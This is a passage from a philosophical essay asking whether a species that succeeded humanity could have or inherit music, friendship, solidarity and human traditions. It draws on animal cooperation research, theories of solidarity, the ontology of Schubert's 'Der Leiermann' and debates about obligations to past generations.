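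Starlings also move back and forth between breeding and helping, so this year's helper may need help next year. One bird had the chance to return the other's help in 528 pairs, and did so in 142 of them. The gap between giving and receiving help averaged 272 days, or about two breeding seasons. Earl and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for kinship, birds in reciprocating pairs helped at about 2.7 times the rate of others. Whether a particular partner had helped a bird mattered more than how much help the bird had received from the whole group.

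The starlings' partnerships resemble old friendships, but they may have other explanations. Earl and colleagues point out that simple learning could lead a bird to stay with partners who had been good to it, without remembering or counting favours. Nor can they rule out that a helper benefits in some other way from keeping its partner alive. Females who stay in the group they were born into never breed there, so nobody can return their help at the nest, yet 55 per cent of the help they gave went to non-relatives. This isn't clear evidence of pure kindness, because starlings in larger groups survive better and the females may therefore benefit from helping.

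*The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* cites evidence that people don't carefully track what they give and receive in close relationships. Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, use a mathematical model to show that natural selection can favour helping between bonded partners who repay each other loosely and late, provided that each has only a few possible partners. So starlings' loose repayment of help is consistent with friendship, but also with a strategy that works without affection.

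Help that couldn't benefit the helper would be better evidence of concern for another's sake. In October 2003, an elephant named Eleanor collapsed in Samburu, in northern Kenya. Iain Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues describe how Grace, the matriarch of a different family, lifted her back onto her feet with her tusks. Eleanor soon fell again. Grace kept trying to raise her and stayed for at least an hour after her own family had moved on. Eleanor died the next day, so she could never have helped Grace in return. This is a single case, and Grace may have acted only on an impulse to get any fallen elephant up, but people often act on impulse too when they help strangers to their feet.

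### Whether only humans share experiences

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared young children with apes for decades, thinks humans bond in ways that other primates don't. In *A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding*, Wolf and Tomasello (2023) accept that many ways of bonding are common to all primates, but they think only humans grow closer by sharing an experience of something else, such as a walk or a topic of conversation. For example, two people who watch a storm come in over the sea each know that the other is watching it too. Wolf and Tomasello think sharing an experience makes people feel closer partly because each learns how good a partner the other is and how the other feels about them.

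If this is right, no other living primate has quite what two old friends have when they go for a walk. Other researchers dispute parts of Tomasello's wider theory. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* argues, for instance, that bonobos who share food with members of other groups count against the theory's claim that only humans are generous to strangers. But even if Tomasello is right about every living animal, the ability is "uniquely human" only in the sense that no other species has evolved it so far. The animals in the opening case gather in the evenings to make sounds and hear one another, and if each knows that the others are listening, they share experiences in just this way.

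The ability to share experiences also matters for the kind of friendship that Cocking and Kennett describe. Judy can change John by teasing him because both can pay attention to the same thing, in this case John. Nobody has reported one bat changing another this way, and it may well require language. Neither the language nor the trait that friends joke about has to be one that humans have.

### Three accounts of solidarity

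Solidarity can unite people who have never met and wouldn't enjoy each other's company. Strikers, for example, don't have to like each other, so a definition of friendship doesn't cover solidarity.

Andrea Sangiovanni's *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015) treats solidarity as something people do together when they share the goal of overcoming a serious hardship, each intends to do their part, and each is ready to share the others' fate in ways relevant to the goal. By this definition, solidarity nearly failed in the Gdańsk strike on its third day, when the management of the Lenin Shipyard agreed to raise pay and take back the crane operator it had sacked, and many workers started to go home. Smaller workplaces had also stopped work, and the authorities could easily have punished them if the shipyard gave up. A tram driver, Henryka Krzywonos, told the shipyard workers that the others would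 be lost without them. Enough shipyard workers stayed to continue the strike, although they had already won their original demands.

Avery Kolers, in *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016), thinks the essential feature of solidarity is deference. People act in solidarity when they join others in a struggle and let those others decide what to do, even if they would have chosen differently themselves. When Californian farmworkers asked Americans to stop buying grapes in the 1960s, some shoppers may have thought a petition would work better. Kolers would say these shoppers acted in solidarity if they gave up grapes anyway, but not if they kept buying grapes and helped in their own way by sending a petition.

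In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Richard Rorty argues that people come to stand with those they once saw as strangers by widening their sense of who "we" are. They often do so because a novel or a newspaper report has made them notice that other people suffer pain and humiliation as they do. He denies that they discover an essence that all human beings share. His examples include the Danes and Italians who hid Jewish neighbours from the Nazis. If asked why they took the risk, he thinks, they would more often have said that the neighbour was from the same town or also had small children than that she was a fellow human being.

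The three accounts disagree about real cases. Someone who shelters a single refugee without asking anyone's advice may have widened her sense of "we", but she hasn't joined a common struggle or deferred to anyone. Yet none of the accounts depends on biology. Sangiovanni requires creatures that can form intentions together, Kolers ones that can set aside their own judgment, and Rorty ones that can recognise another's pain. Rorty's view even counts against tying solidarity to the species, because he thinks "she's human" is one of the weaker reasons people have for taking risks for one another.

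### Solidarity among humans

People nevertheless speak of *human solidarity*, meaning the solidarity of human beings with one another. No member of another species could belong to it. This can look like a short proof that solidarity is uniquely human:

1. Only humans can take part in human solidarity.
2. After a replacement, there are no humans.
3. So human solidarity has ended.
4. So a good that only humans could have has ended.

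The first three lines are true, and in one sense so is the fourth. But "human" in "human solidarity" specifies who the members are, not what they do for one another or why that is worth doing. Only sisters can belong to a sisterhood, but it doesn't follow that brothers can't be just as devoted to each other. Similarly, the animals in the opening case can't take part in human solidarity, but they can have a solidarity of their own that humans couldn't have joined.

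The premise that only humans can take part therefore describes who can belong to one particular instance of solidarity. Showing that solidarity itself is uniquely human would require finding a feature that makes solidarity valuable and that no other species could have. Being human is not such a feature, because a group of humans who never helped one another would have it and still lack solidarity.

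A defender of human solidarity could reply that it is special because it includes everybody, whereas most solidarities, such as those of a trade or a nation, leave people out. That is a good reason to admire it, but a successor species that stood by every one of its own members would deserve the same admiration for the same reason. If humans and the successors ever lived at the same time, a solidarity only for humans would no longer include everybody, and its defender would have a reason to widen it.

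Members of a group also owe each other more than they owe outsiders. A miner who crosses a picket line betrays the other miners in a way that a tourist who crosses it doesn't. Humans might likewise owe other humans a loyalty they don't owe the successors, as the resisters in Williams's story believe. But they can owe it only if there is somebody to owe it to. When the last miner in a town retires and the union branch closes, she hasn't let anyone down, and the miners in the next country are no less loyal to each other.

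### Bonobos from neighbouring groups

Researchers discussing cooperation with outsiders among living animals often mention bonobos first. Samuni and Surbeck's *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023) reports on two groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which together included 31 adults (Harvard Gazette, *Insight into evolution of cooperation*, 2023). The groups met 95 times over two years, for periods ranging from under an hour to more than two weeks. These meetings took up a fifth of the observation time, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

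The bonobos cooperated with outsiders in much the same ways as with members of their own group, but less often. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* gives the proportions.

| Behaviour | Share that took place between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Grooming | 10 per cent |
| Sharing food | 6 per cent |
| Joining forces against a third bonobo | 15 per cent |

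In a study of two bonobo groups, only 14 per cent of the bonobos who shared food with a partner from the other group got any back from that partner. But bonobos who cooperated a lot within their own group sought out similarly cooperative bonobos in the other. The two groups were not merging. The New York Times (2023) reports that one group hunted small antelopes and the other squirrels, and that the researchers found no offspring with parents from both.

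Samuni and Surbeck conclude that humans aren't alone in cooperating with unrelated members of other groups for no immediate return. This seems justified, although they studied only two groups of bonobos, and other groups mix with their neighbours more or less than these did. The outsiders also weren't exactly strangers, since the two groups spent a fifth of their time together.

Female bonobos at another site, Wamba, come closer to solidarity. Nahoko Tokuyama and Takeshi Furuichi reported in 2016 that females joined forces against males, usually after a male had been aggressive to at least one of them, and that older females often supported younger ones. A female who joins in when she isn't under attack takes some risk for another. She may also make the males less likely to attack her later, just as a striker who helps win higher pay for everyone also gets the raise. Such coalitions don't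 seem to defend one group against another. According to *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, bonobos formed fewer coalitions when another group was nearby, and sometimes included members of that group.

### Dolphins with a common aim

Male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, have some of the most elaborate alliances of any animal except humans. Two or three males work together to keep a female with them, sometimes by force. Several of these small teams form a larger alliance, whose members help one another take females from rivals or keep their own. Some of the larger alliances also cooperate with each other. In a 2022 study of the ties among 121 males, Richard Connor and colleagues found that males with better connections between alliances had more time with females. In an earlier experiment, Stephanie King and colleagues played recordings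 of males' individual whistles from underwater loudspeakers. Males responded most strongly to the whistles of those who had reliably helped in their larger alliance, including some who weren't close companions.

This looks much like knowing who is on your side. The male dolphins share an aim, each does his part, and they risk injury in one another's fights. But it is an odd example of solidarity, because the female is the one who could use help. Science News also contrasts the dolphins with the bonobos, because a male dolphin who helps clearly improves his own chances of mating. AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023) notes that male chimpanzees also form strong bonds and support each other in fights.

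The dolphins' bad aim may not rule out solidarity, because humans also stand together for bad aims. White miners on the Witwatersrand in South Africa went on strike in 1922, partly to stop the mine owners from giving their jobs to Black workers on lower pay. Some marched under a banner that called on the workers of the world to unite for a white South Africa. They shared a goal and a hardship, and many of them died for it, so Sangiovanni's definition seems to fit them. But people who hope that solidarity will outlast humanity mean making some sacrifice to stand with others against an injustice, which takes more than a reliable alliance.

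### Causes, injustice and strangers

A *cause* is a shared aim that people can support even if they gain nothing from it. During the British coal miners' strike of 1984 and 1985, a group of lesbians and gay men in London collected money for mining families in South Wales, although a victory for the miners would not have raised their own pay. Male dolphins can join alliances but, so far as anyone knows, they can't judge an alliance's aims to be right and support them from a distance for that reason.

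Solidarity also requires some idea that a situation can be unfair. In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys exchange tokens for pieces of cucumber. Some refused the cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape, which capuchins like much better. The refusals may reflect disappointment with an experimenter who has grapes and offers cucumber, though people often take them as evidence of a sense of injustice. When Oded Ritov and colleagues combined the results of 23 such studies in 2024, they found no good evidence that animals object to unequal treatment as such. Even a monkey that did object would be complaining on its own behalf, so the test for solidarity is whether the monkey with the grape would ever give it up.

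Katrin Riedl and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2012, with a theft like the one in the opening case. One chimpanzee could steal another's food, and a third could then make the thief lose it by collapsing the platform it was on. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the stolen food was their own, but not when it belonged to another chimpanzee, even a close relative. They acted like the animals who had lost their food stores, not like the ones who stopped work on their behalf, though chimpanzees in the wild may behave differently.

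In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues trapped rats in small tubes that another rat could open from the outside. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but generally not strangers of a different-coloured strain. If they had lived with one rat of the other strain, however, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth among the other strain helped that strain but not their own. This would have interested Rorty, because whom the rats helped depended on the company they had kept, not on their own strain.

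A rat gives up very little when it opens a door to free another rat. The shipyard workers who stayed in Gdańsk risked arrest, and ten years earlier soldiers had shot strikers in the same city. The animals in the opening case also give something up when they stop work, for a group that may never be able to return the help. To compare rats with these animals, researchers would have to test whether a rat would go hungry for several days to free a rat it had never met.

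## Whether existing works and traditions could pass to a successor

The Gdańsk strikers' demands included a monument to the workers who had died there in 1970. They saw themselves as continuing what others had begun, unlike a rat that opens a door to free another rat. A successor species could have its own music, friendship and solidarity without continuing anything human. Whether it could also take over human works and traditions depends on how much of them reaches the successors and what they can do with it.

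### A song in a sealed box

"Der Leiermann" ("The Hurdy-Gurdy Man") is the last song of *Winterreise*. An old man stands barefoot on the ice outside a village, cranking his instrument. Nobody listens, and his plate for coins stays empty. The traveller asks whether the old man will accompany his songs, and the cycle ends without an answer.

Suppose a successor species digs up a copy of the score and a textbook of musical notation. Its members can tell pitches apart as accurately as we can, but no pitch sounds higher or lower to them than another, just as coffee doesn't smell higher or lower than soap. The claim that the song has survived could then mean several things.

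| What might survive | What it is | How much the finders have |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Marks from which someone can recover the notes and words | All of it |
| The work | The song itself, which can have many copies and performances | Philosophers disagree about what this takes |
| A performance | An event in which somebody sings and plays the song | As much as they can build instruments for |
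| Appreciation | Hearing what is good about the song | Some of it |

Humans are already in a similar position with very old music. The Seikilos epitaph, a Greek tombstone roughly 1,900 years old, carries a short song with musical notation for its melody. Scholars can read the notation and singers perform the song, but nobody knows exactly how a Greek listener would have wanted it to sound.

People hear music as moving, above all in the rise and fall of a melody, although Levinson points out in *Musical form and musical perception* that nothing in it literally moves in that way. The finders of "Der Leiermann" could learn from the score that the frequencies increase as the traveller asks his question, but they wouldn't hear his voice rise. Levinson (1998) also argues in *Musical meaning* that understanding music takes more than grasping the relationships between its sounds. The finders would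 have all those relationships on paper, but they could be like someone who can explain why a joke is funny but has never laughed at it.

### Whether it is still Schubert's song

Whether even a perfect performance would be a performance of Schubert's song depends on what a musical work is. In *The ontology of music* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Levinson argues that a work can't be its score, because people see scores and hear works, and a work can survive the loss of every copy of its score. He also denies that a work is just a pattern of sounds, because such a pattern was always possible and so no composer could have created it. In addition, two composers in different circumstances could arrive at the same pattern, yet only one of the results might be witty or original.

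Levinson concludes that a work is a pattern as a particular composer picked it out in a particular musical setting. Dodd (2008), in *Musical Works*, gives the formula as

ψ-as-indicated-by-*A*-at-*t*,

where ψ is a structure of sounds produced by specified means, *A* is the composer and *t* is the time. For "Der Leiermann", ψ is a pattern for voice and piano, *A* is Schubert and *t* is 1827. If the successors composed the same notes without ever having heard of Schubert, *A* and *t* would be different, so theirs would be another work. But a species that dug up his score and followed it could be performing his song. Levinson's view therefore excludes a coincidence but not an heir, and it doesn't matter to which species the heir belongs.

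The instrument a composer specifies could matter more. Schubert wrote a piano part that imitates a hurdy-gurdy, and if someone played it on a real hurdy-gurdy, it would no longer be an imitation. Successors who played everything on one electronic instrument would also lose the imitation, even if they played every note accurately.

Dodd defends the rival view that a work is a type of sound-event. "Der Leiermann" is one type with many performances, just as the word "winter" is one type with many printed instances. This explains how singers in Vienna and Osaka can perform the same song on the same evening. But such types exist at all times, so Schubert discovered the song rather than created it, though discovering it took great creativity. Dodd also thinks that works that sound exactly alike are the same work, so successors who happened to write the same notes would have discovered the same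 song.

Many philosophers think the view that composers discover their works gives composers too little credit. Dodd answers that originality belongs to composers and what they do, not to the works they find. He also reports Stefano Predelli's objection to Levinson. Showing someone the tallest building on campus doesn't create a new object, the building-as-shown-by-you, so it is unclear why picking out a pattern of notes should.

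Neither view makes it hard for a work to outlast humanity. On Dodd's view, "Der Leiermann" existed before Schubert and will exist after the Sun has died. Dodd adds that many have thought musical works "once created, last forever", a phrase he takes from Levinson. If so, human extinction wouldn't destroy any music. But in that sense Monteverdi's *L'Arianna* also still exists, even though its score is lost and no one can hear the opera without it.

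Guy Rohrbaugh's view is closer to how people talk about lost music. He treats works as historical things that come into existence, can change and can end, and depend on their performances, recordings, copies and traces in memory. On this view, most of *L'Arianna* no longer exists, and "Der Leiermann" will last as long as the copy in the box. Dodd thinks ordinary musical practice doesn't settle which view is right. The question of replacement may not depend on the answer, because people mind the loss of *L'Arianna* because nobody can hear it, which is true on all three views.

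### Knowing what to listen for

Even if the finders had human hearing, they could badly misunderstand the song. In *Categories of Art*, Walton (1970) imagines a society that has no paintings but makes *guernicas*, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded in relief, some with jagged peaks and others with rolling hills. Picasso's picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. Viewers in that society would notice its flatness, which people used to paintings take for granted, and would take for granted the shapes that those people find violent. Walton suggests that they might find the picture "cold, stark, lifeless", or restful, or merely dull (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

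Walton calls a feature *standard* if it helps to place a work in a category, *variable* if it can differ between works in that category, and *contra-standard* if it tends to exclude a work from it. In Schubert's "Der Leiermann", the pianist's left hand keeps returning to the same two bare notes. Listeners who know his other songs expect the harmony to move, so they hear emptiness and cold. But if all the successors' music had a drone, the drone would be standard for them, so they would hardly notice it and might find the song rather cheerful.

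Walton thinks some categories are the right ones in which to perceive a work, partly because its maker intended them or the maker's society recognised them. On this view, successors who missed the coldness of Schubert's "Der Leiermann" would be mishearing it, not simply showing a different taste. To hear that coldness, they would need to know many songs in which the harmony moves. A single score would therefore be a poor inheritance, and a library of ordinary songs might do more to help them understand Schubert than a second masterpiece would.

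Humans have already sent music to listeners they know nothing about. In 1977, NASA launched the two Voyager probes, each carrying a gold-plated copper record. A committee led by the astronomer Carl Sagan chose about ninety minutes of music, including Bach, Chuck Berry and a Peruvian wedding song. Diagrams on the cover show how to play the record and give its speed in units based on a property of hydrogen atoms, since a finder wouldn't know what a minute is. Voyager 1 will take about 40,000 years to come within two light years of another star.

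The Golden Record contains performances, so a finder wouldn't have to decode notation or build a piano, but its makers could do much less to help a finder appreciate the music. On one track, "Dark Was the Night, Cold Was the Ground", Blind Willie Johnson plays slide guitar and moans without words. The title comes from a hymn about Jesus's night in Gethsemane, and the moaning recalls how some congregations in the American South sang hymns. The record has 27 pieces from all over the world but only one or two from most traditions, so a finder couldn't tell what was usual in Johnson's kind of music and what was his own. Twenty-seven blues and gospel recordings would have helped a finder understand Johnson better, but they would have represented humanity much less fairly.

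### From works to traditions

Analytic philosophers have mostly discussed Western classical music, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. The question of whether a work survives suits a Schubert song better than it suits another track on the Golden Record, on which Kesarbai Kerkar sings a raga. A raga is a framework for improvisation that guides which notes a singer uses and stresses. The record preserves about three and a half minutes of Kerkar's singing, but not her ability to sing the same raga differently the next night, which took her years to learn from her teachers.

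A tradition in this sense is something people keep doing, and a complete archive of it could outlast it. Musicians can sometimes restart one without a living teacher. Very few people played the viola da gamba in the nineteenth century, but students can now learn it at conservatories, because enthusiasts such as Arnold Dolmetsch studied old instruments and instruction books. But Dolmetsch was a trained violinist who could already read most of the notation. The finders of the box would lack even a related tradition, so they would have to guess at everything that had seemed too obvious to include in the textbook.

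Machines raised by humans could do better, because for a time they would have human teachers. A singer could stop them in the middle of "Der Leiermann" and say they were making the old man too sad. If the machines later taught others, the tradition would have passed to a new species without a break.

### Whether another species could finish human business

Some human activities aim at a goal, and it may matter that someone reaches it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that humanity's past struck him as an exciting story with "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete", and that it would be a shame if the story stopped soon. He called it a great "biological and spiritual adventure". But he regarded his wish for it to continue as a personal preference, not a principle that others had to accept.

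Jonathan Knutzen, in *Unfinished Business*, looks for a reason in Bennett's remark that could also apply to other people. He distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, from *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or bringing it closer to completion. His main example of progress-value is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years," after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux.

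Knutzen thinks progress has value apart from making lives happier. Discovering a unified theory of physics, he thinks, would make humanity's future more meaningful even if it made nobody better off. A sceptic might compare this to people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space when nobody is there to see it. Knutzen has some sympathy with the comparison, but replies that scientists, unlike the people holding the lights, are pursuing something worth having and can find meaning in it.

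This gives little support to music, friendship and solidarity. Friends aren't trying to complete their friendship. A just world is a goal, but Knutzen argues that it gives us reason to make any future just, not to ensure that there is one. For example, there would be no need for a campaign against hunger if nobody were left to go hungry.

In rare cases, a successor could finish a musical performance that humans began. In 2001, a church in Halberstadt, Germany, began a performance of John Cage's organ piece *ORGAN²/ASLSP* (*As Slow as Possible*) that will last until 2640, with years between some note changes. If humanity died out in 2300 and its machines kept changing the notes on the right dates, they would complete the same performance. A species that found the score a million years later could only give a new one.

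Science seems similar. Knutzen compares it to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even if they die before it. He describes the later runners as human beings, but says they needn't be any particular people. His reasoning doesn't seem to require them to be human, since understanding nature would be just as great an achievement for machines. But they would have to continue the work of earlier scientists. If a separately evolved species worked out all of physics without having heard of Newton, it would understand nature but would not have continued human science.

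It isn't obvious why humans should mind this. Knutzen says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about our own small contribution, and that we can find the achievement important whether or not we contribute. But he also says that what matters is pursuing projects already "up and running". If our contribution is so unimportant, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the successors finish our physics or theirs. A defender could say that if they don't finish ours, everyone who worked on it will have worked in vain. This appeals to what we owe those people, which Knutzen sets aside.

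### Sacrifices that someone else could make worthwhile

Kaczmarek and Beard appeal to a debt of this kind in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). They argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the people who sacrificed their lives, health and livelihoods for future generations.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a man called Jeff who needs a new liver. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. They think Jeff wrongs Michael by wasting the gift. More generally, they think that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

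Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about whether being brought into existence benefits people. She also denies that failing to make the most of a gift betrays the giver's trust, because trust requires an agreement. If a man gives his neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, they don't betray him by spending it on a new kitchen.

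Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray him, but may be justified if giving up the kitchen would be too great a sacrifice. They don't think this kind of trust needs an agreement. They also don't think there is a line between worthwhile sacrifices and others, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. As for existence, they point out that people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who helped prevent nuclear war, although many of those people would never have been born if the war had happened. That suggests existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing.

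Saying that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile answers the complaint about where to draw the line, but it also weakens the case against extinction. If a sacrifice has already benefited people for five hundred years, another generation may make it only slightly more worthwhile. People who have freely decided not to have children could say, like the neighbours with the kitchen, that having them is too much to ask.

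The argument gives even less reason to insist on human heirs. Kaczmarek and Beard say that beneficiaries owe it to those who made sacrifices to respond to the reasons those sacrifices create, not to carry out their wishes. Suppose the neighbours had no children and spent the million dollars on educating a family across town. The giver might be disappointed, but he could hardly say they had wasted his money. Similarly, if machines brought up by humans treated sick animals using what generations of doctors had learned, they would make those doctors' sacrifices more worthwhile. A doctor who had worked only for her own grandchildren's sake might not be consoled, but on this account her wishes don't settle whether the heirs must be human.

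Even the animals in the opening case could benefit from some human sacrifices. A nuclear war in 1983 might have wiped out their ancestors, so they might owe their existence partly to Petrov without knowing it. But they would get nothing from the Gdańsk strikers, who risked their freedom for unions and wages in a country that would no longer exist by the animals' time. The strikers' sacrifice could still have been well worth it for what it did for Poles.

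### A conversation with the dead

The Oxford Uehiro Centre post describes culture as a conversation that extinction would end unless someone else took it up. This comparison suits music better than the relay race does, because a good conversation needn't have a goal. Brahms answered Schubert more than sixty years after Schubert's death by setting new words to the tune of "Der Leiermann" in a canon for women's voices. A successor could answer the song too, which would do more for it than only preserving it.

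A commenter on the post doubts that humans can say whether their project would have been in vain, because the only remaining judges might have standards we couldn't understand. The author answers that we can judge it now by imagining the future, as we do when deciding whether to take a job. That seems right about our own hopes. But a conversation also depends on how the other party understands what we said, and successors who thought "Der Leiermann" was a cheerful dance would be replying to something Schubert hadn't said.

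Friendships can't pass to a successor unless the friends themselves survive as uploads. A successor could read Montaigne's essay about La Boétie and become a better friend to somebody else, but it couldn't take over their friendship. Causes can sometimes pass on. No one could win fair wages for human miners after the last miner had died, but whales might still need protection. A species that learned why people had campaigned against whaling could carry on the campaign.

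The successors who might follow humanity could therefore inherit very different amounts.

| Who comes next | Human works | Human traditions | Human science | Past human sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants who learn from their parents | They know many already | They can carry them on | They can carry it on | They benefit from many |
| Sentient machines brought up by humans | They can perform them, and may learn to appreciate them | They can carry them on if humans teach them in time | They can carry it on | They benefit from many |
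| Strangers who find human records | They can decode them, but must learn how to listen | They may revive a few | They can use whatever they don't already know | They benefit from any knowledge they use |
| Animals that never learn of humans | They have none, except perhaps by coincidence | They have only their own | They have to begin again | They benefit mainly from a habitable planet |

The rows nearer the top preserve more of what the conservative values, but they don't necessarily contain better music. Suppose the machines had kept everything humans ever recorded and could perform "Der Leiermann" perfectly, but in a million years had never wanted to make a song of their own. Suppose also that the animals had never heard of Schubert but had made new music every evening. Someone who cared only about preserving human works would choose the machines, but anyone who loves music has a good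 reason to choose the animals.

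## How likely a successor species would be to have these goods

The animals' evening music is an assumption of the opening case. Another species could have music, friendship and solidarity, but a successor to humanity could also be intelligent and sentient without having them. Someone who thinks it matters only which kinds of good exist, and so isn't troubled by replacement as such, should still want to know whether any species would succeed humanity and what it would be like.

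### An intelligent animal that lives alone

Octopuses solve problems, use tools and find their way around, and some of them play. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes their intelligence as general, meaning that they can use it in many kinds of situations beyond the tasks their usual way of life requires. Yet most of them live alone, which fits poorly with the popular theory that large brains evolved to keep track of allies and rivals.

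In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 4,000 papers for data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish to find out which traits go with large brains. Species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water tended to have larger brains for their body size. Species that gather in groups had, if anything, smaller brains than solitary ones, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the octopuses counted as gregarious, and at least 21 of the 79 species sometimes eat their own kind.

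These are correlations, so they don't prove that life on the seafloor made octopuses clever. One leading explanation is that their ancestors lost their shells and then had to compete with fish and avoid being eaten. Whatever the cause, a lineage can evolve a large brain and flexible behaviour without much social life.

Descendants of octopuses could become as intelligent as humans and stay solitary, perhaps with music but without friendship or solidarity. They might not be lonely, however. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against projecting human minds into other animals' bodies, because an animal's body and surroundings shape how it learns and what it knows.

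A successor species that built a civilisation would be much more likely to be social than one that was merely intelligent. Basava and colleagues tested their data against a mathematical model of how brains and learning evolve together. Under most conditions in the model, animals work things out mainly for themselves. Under a small range of conditions they learn mostly from one another, and only a narrow set leads to *cumulative culture*, in which each generation improves on what earlier ones knew. Advanced technology needs cumulative culture, and it is hard for animals to learn from neighbours that may eat them.

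Octopuses may not have to be solitary. At a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where their dens are close together, researchers have filmed them throwing silt and shells, some of which hit other octopuses. These octopuses have more of a social life than most, though this isn't friendship.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life. He was writing about the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in the Canadian Rockies about half a billion years old. It preserves many bizarre animals that left no descendants, along with a small relative of the vertebrates that Gould thought nobody present at the time would have expected to survive. If other animals had survived instead, there might have been no fish, mammals or humans. Later accidents mattered too, such as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

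Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He stresses *convergence*, in which different lineages independently evolve similar features, such as eyes, wings and streamlined bodies. According to Big Think, he believes that physical and biological constraints push evolution towards the same few solutions, and that self-conscious, intelligent life was therefore likely. *Inevitable Humans*, a review of his book *Life's Solution*, calls the argument powerful but asks whether it deals adequately with co-option, in which a feature that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they were used for flight.

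Evolution sometimes repeats itself closely. Big Think describes how white-throated rails flew from Madagascar to Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, found no predators and evolved into flightless birds, which drowned when the sea covered the atoll. After the sea fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar and lost the power of flight again. This is a poor guide to what would follow human extinction, because the rails' ancestral species had survived on Madagascar. Humans have no such surviving population, so evolution would have to start from a relative such as the chimpanzee, or from something less like us.

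Rachell Powell, a philosopher at Boston University and the author of *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), thinks minds are likely to evolve repeatedly but civilisations are not. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she points out that our existence is weak evidence of how common intelligence is, since if it had never evolved here, nobody would be around to ask. But brains and active bodies evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods and in the ancestors of octopuses. This is informative because humans could have existed on a planet where no other lineage had evolved a mind. Powell is especially impressed by bees, which can learn the idea of "same" or "different" from shapes and then apply it to smells.

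She also warns that whether a repetition counts against Gould depends on its cause. Two lineages may evolve the same trait partly because they inherited the same genes for building bodies. This weakens any inference from bees to life on distant planets, but it matters much less for a successor on Earth, which would probably have inherited those genes too.

Powell thinks luck played its largest part in cumulative culture. She estimates that humans had little cumulative culture for 99 per cent of their history, although they already had the bodies and probably most of the mental abilities they have now. That figure is open to dispute, since Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault argued in 2024, from the number of steps needed to make various stone tools, that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago. Even if they are right, farming and cities came very late, and a small population could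 easily have died out before then.

If Powell is right, the improbable step made symphonies and trade unions possible, but friendship didn't depend on it. A Neanderthal man buried in Shanidar Cave in Iraq had lived for years with a withered arm and other serious injuries, probably because others helped him. A successor species might have friends and songs without ever inventing writing. Its music would be less varied than ours, but it could still include lullabies, which require no formal training.

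### Whether anyone would come next

Toby Ord told Big Think that there is "a much smaller chance than people imagine" of something like us evolving again. He thinks the Earth has about 500 million years left before it becomes too hot for complex life, half of what Parfit assumed. The article nevertheless calls it an overwhelmingly safe bet that intelligence would evolve again in that time. The only reason it gives is the convergence that Conway Morris describes, and Ord's remark suggests that he doesn't share the article's confidence.

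In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also thinks a successor civilisation is far from assured, although he accepts that another technologically capable species would have plenty of time to evolve. Our galaxy contains a vast number of planets, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. This suggests that at least one step on the way to an advanced civilisation is very unlikely. If that step was an early one, such as the origin of complex cells, crows and chimpanzees are already past it, but if it came between clever animals and advanced technology, the next species would need the same luck that humans had.

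The chance also depends on how humanity ended. A virus that infected only humans would leave the other apes alive, but a big enough asteroid might kill every large land animal. If hostile machines killed everyone, they might not let a rival species evolve.

The loss of music on Earth would perhaps matter less if music existed elsewhere. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, cite the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if Earth has the only sentient life in the universe, the end of that life might be the end of all value. If there are civilisations elsewhere, human extinction wouldn't remove music or friendship from the universe, which is a consolation to someone who mainly fears that these goods will vanish altogether.

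The possibility of civilisations on other planets is less reassuring to someone who thinks that more music and friendship would be better. Those civilisations would exist whether or not humanity died out, so they wouldn't make up for its absence as a successor would. The exception is a civilisation that would later settle places humans could have settled, because human extinction would then partly determine who lived there.

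A successor on Earth and civilisations elsewhere also tend to be likely or unlikely together, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. There may well be both if it evolves easily, but there may be neither if it took a series of unlikely accidents.

### What might lead a species to each good

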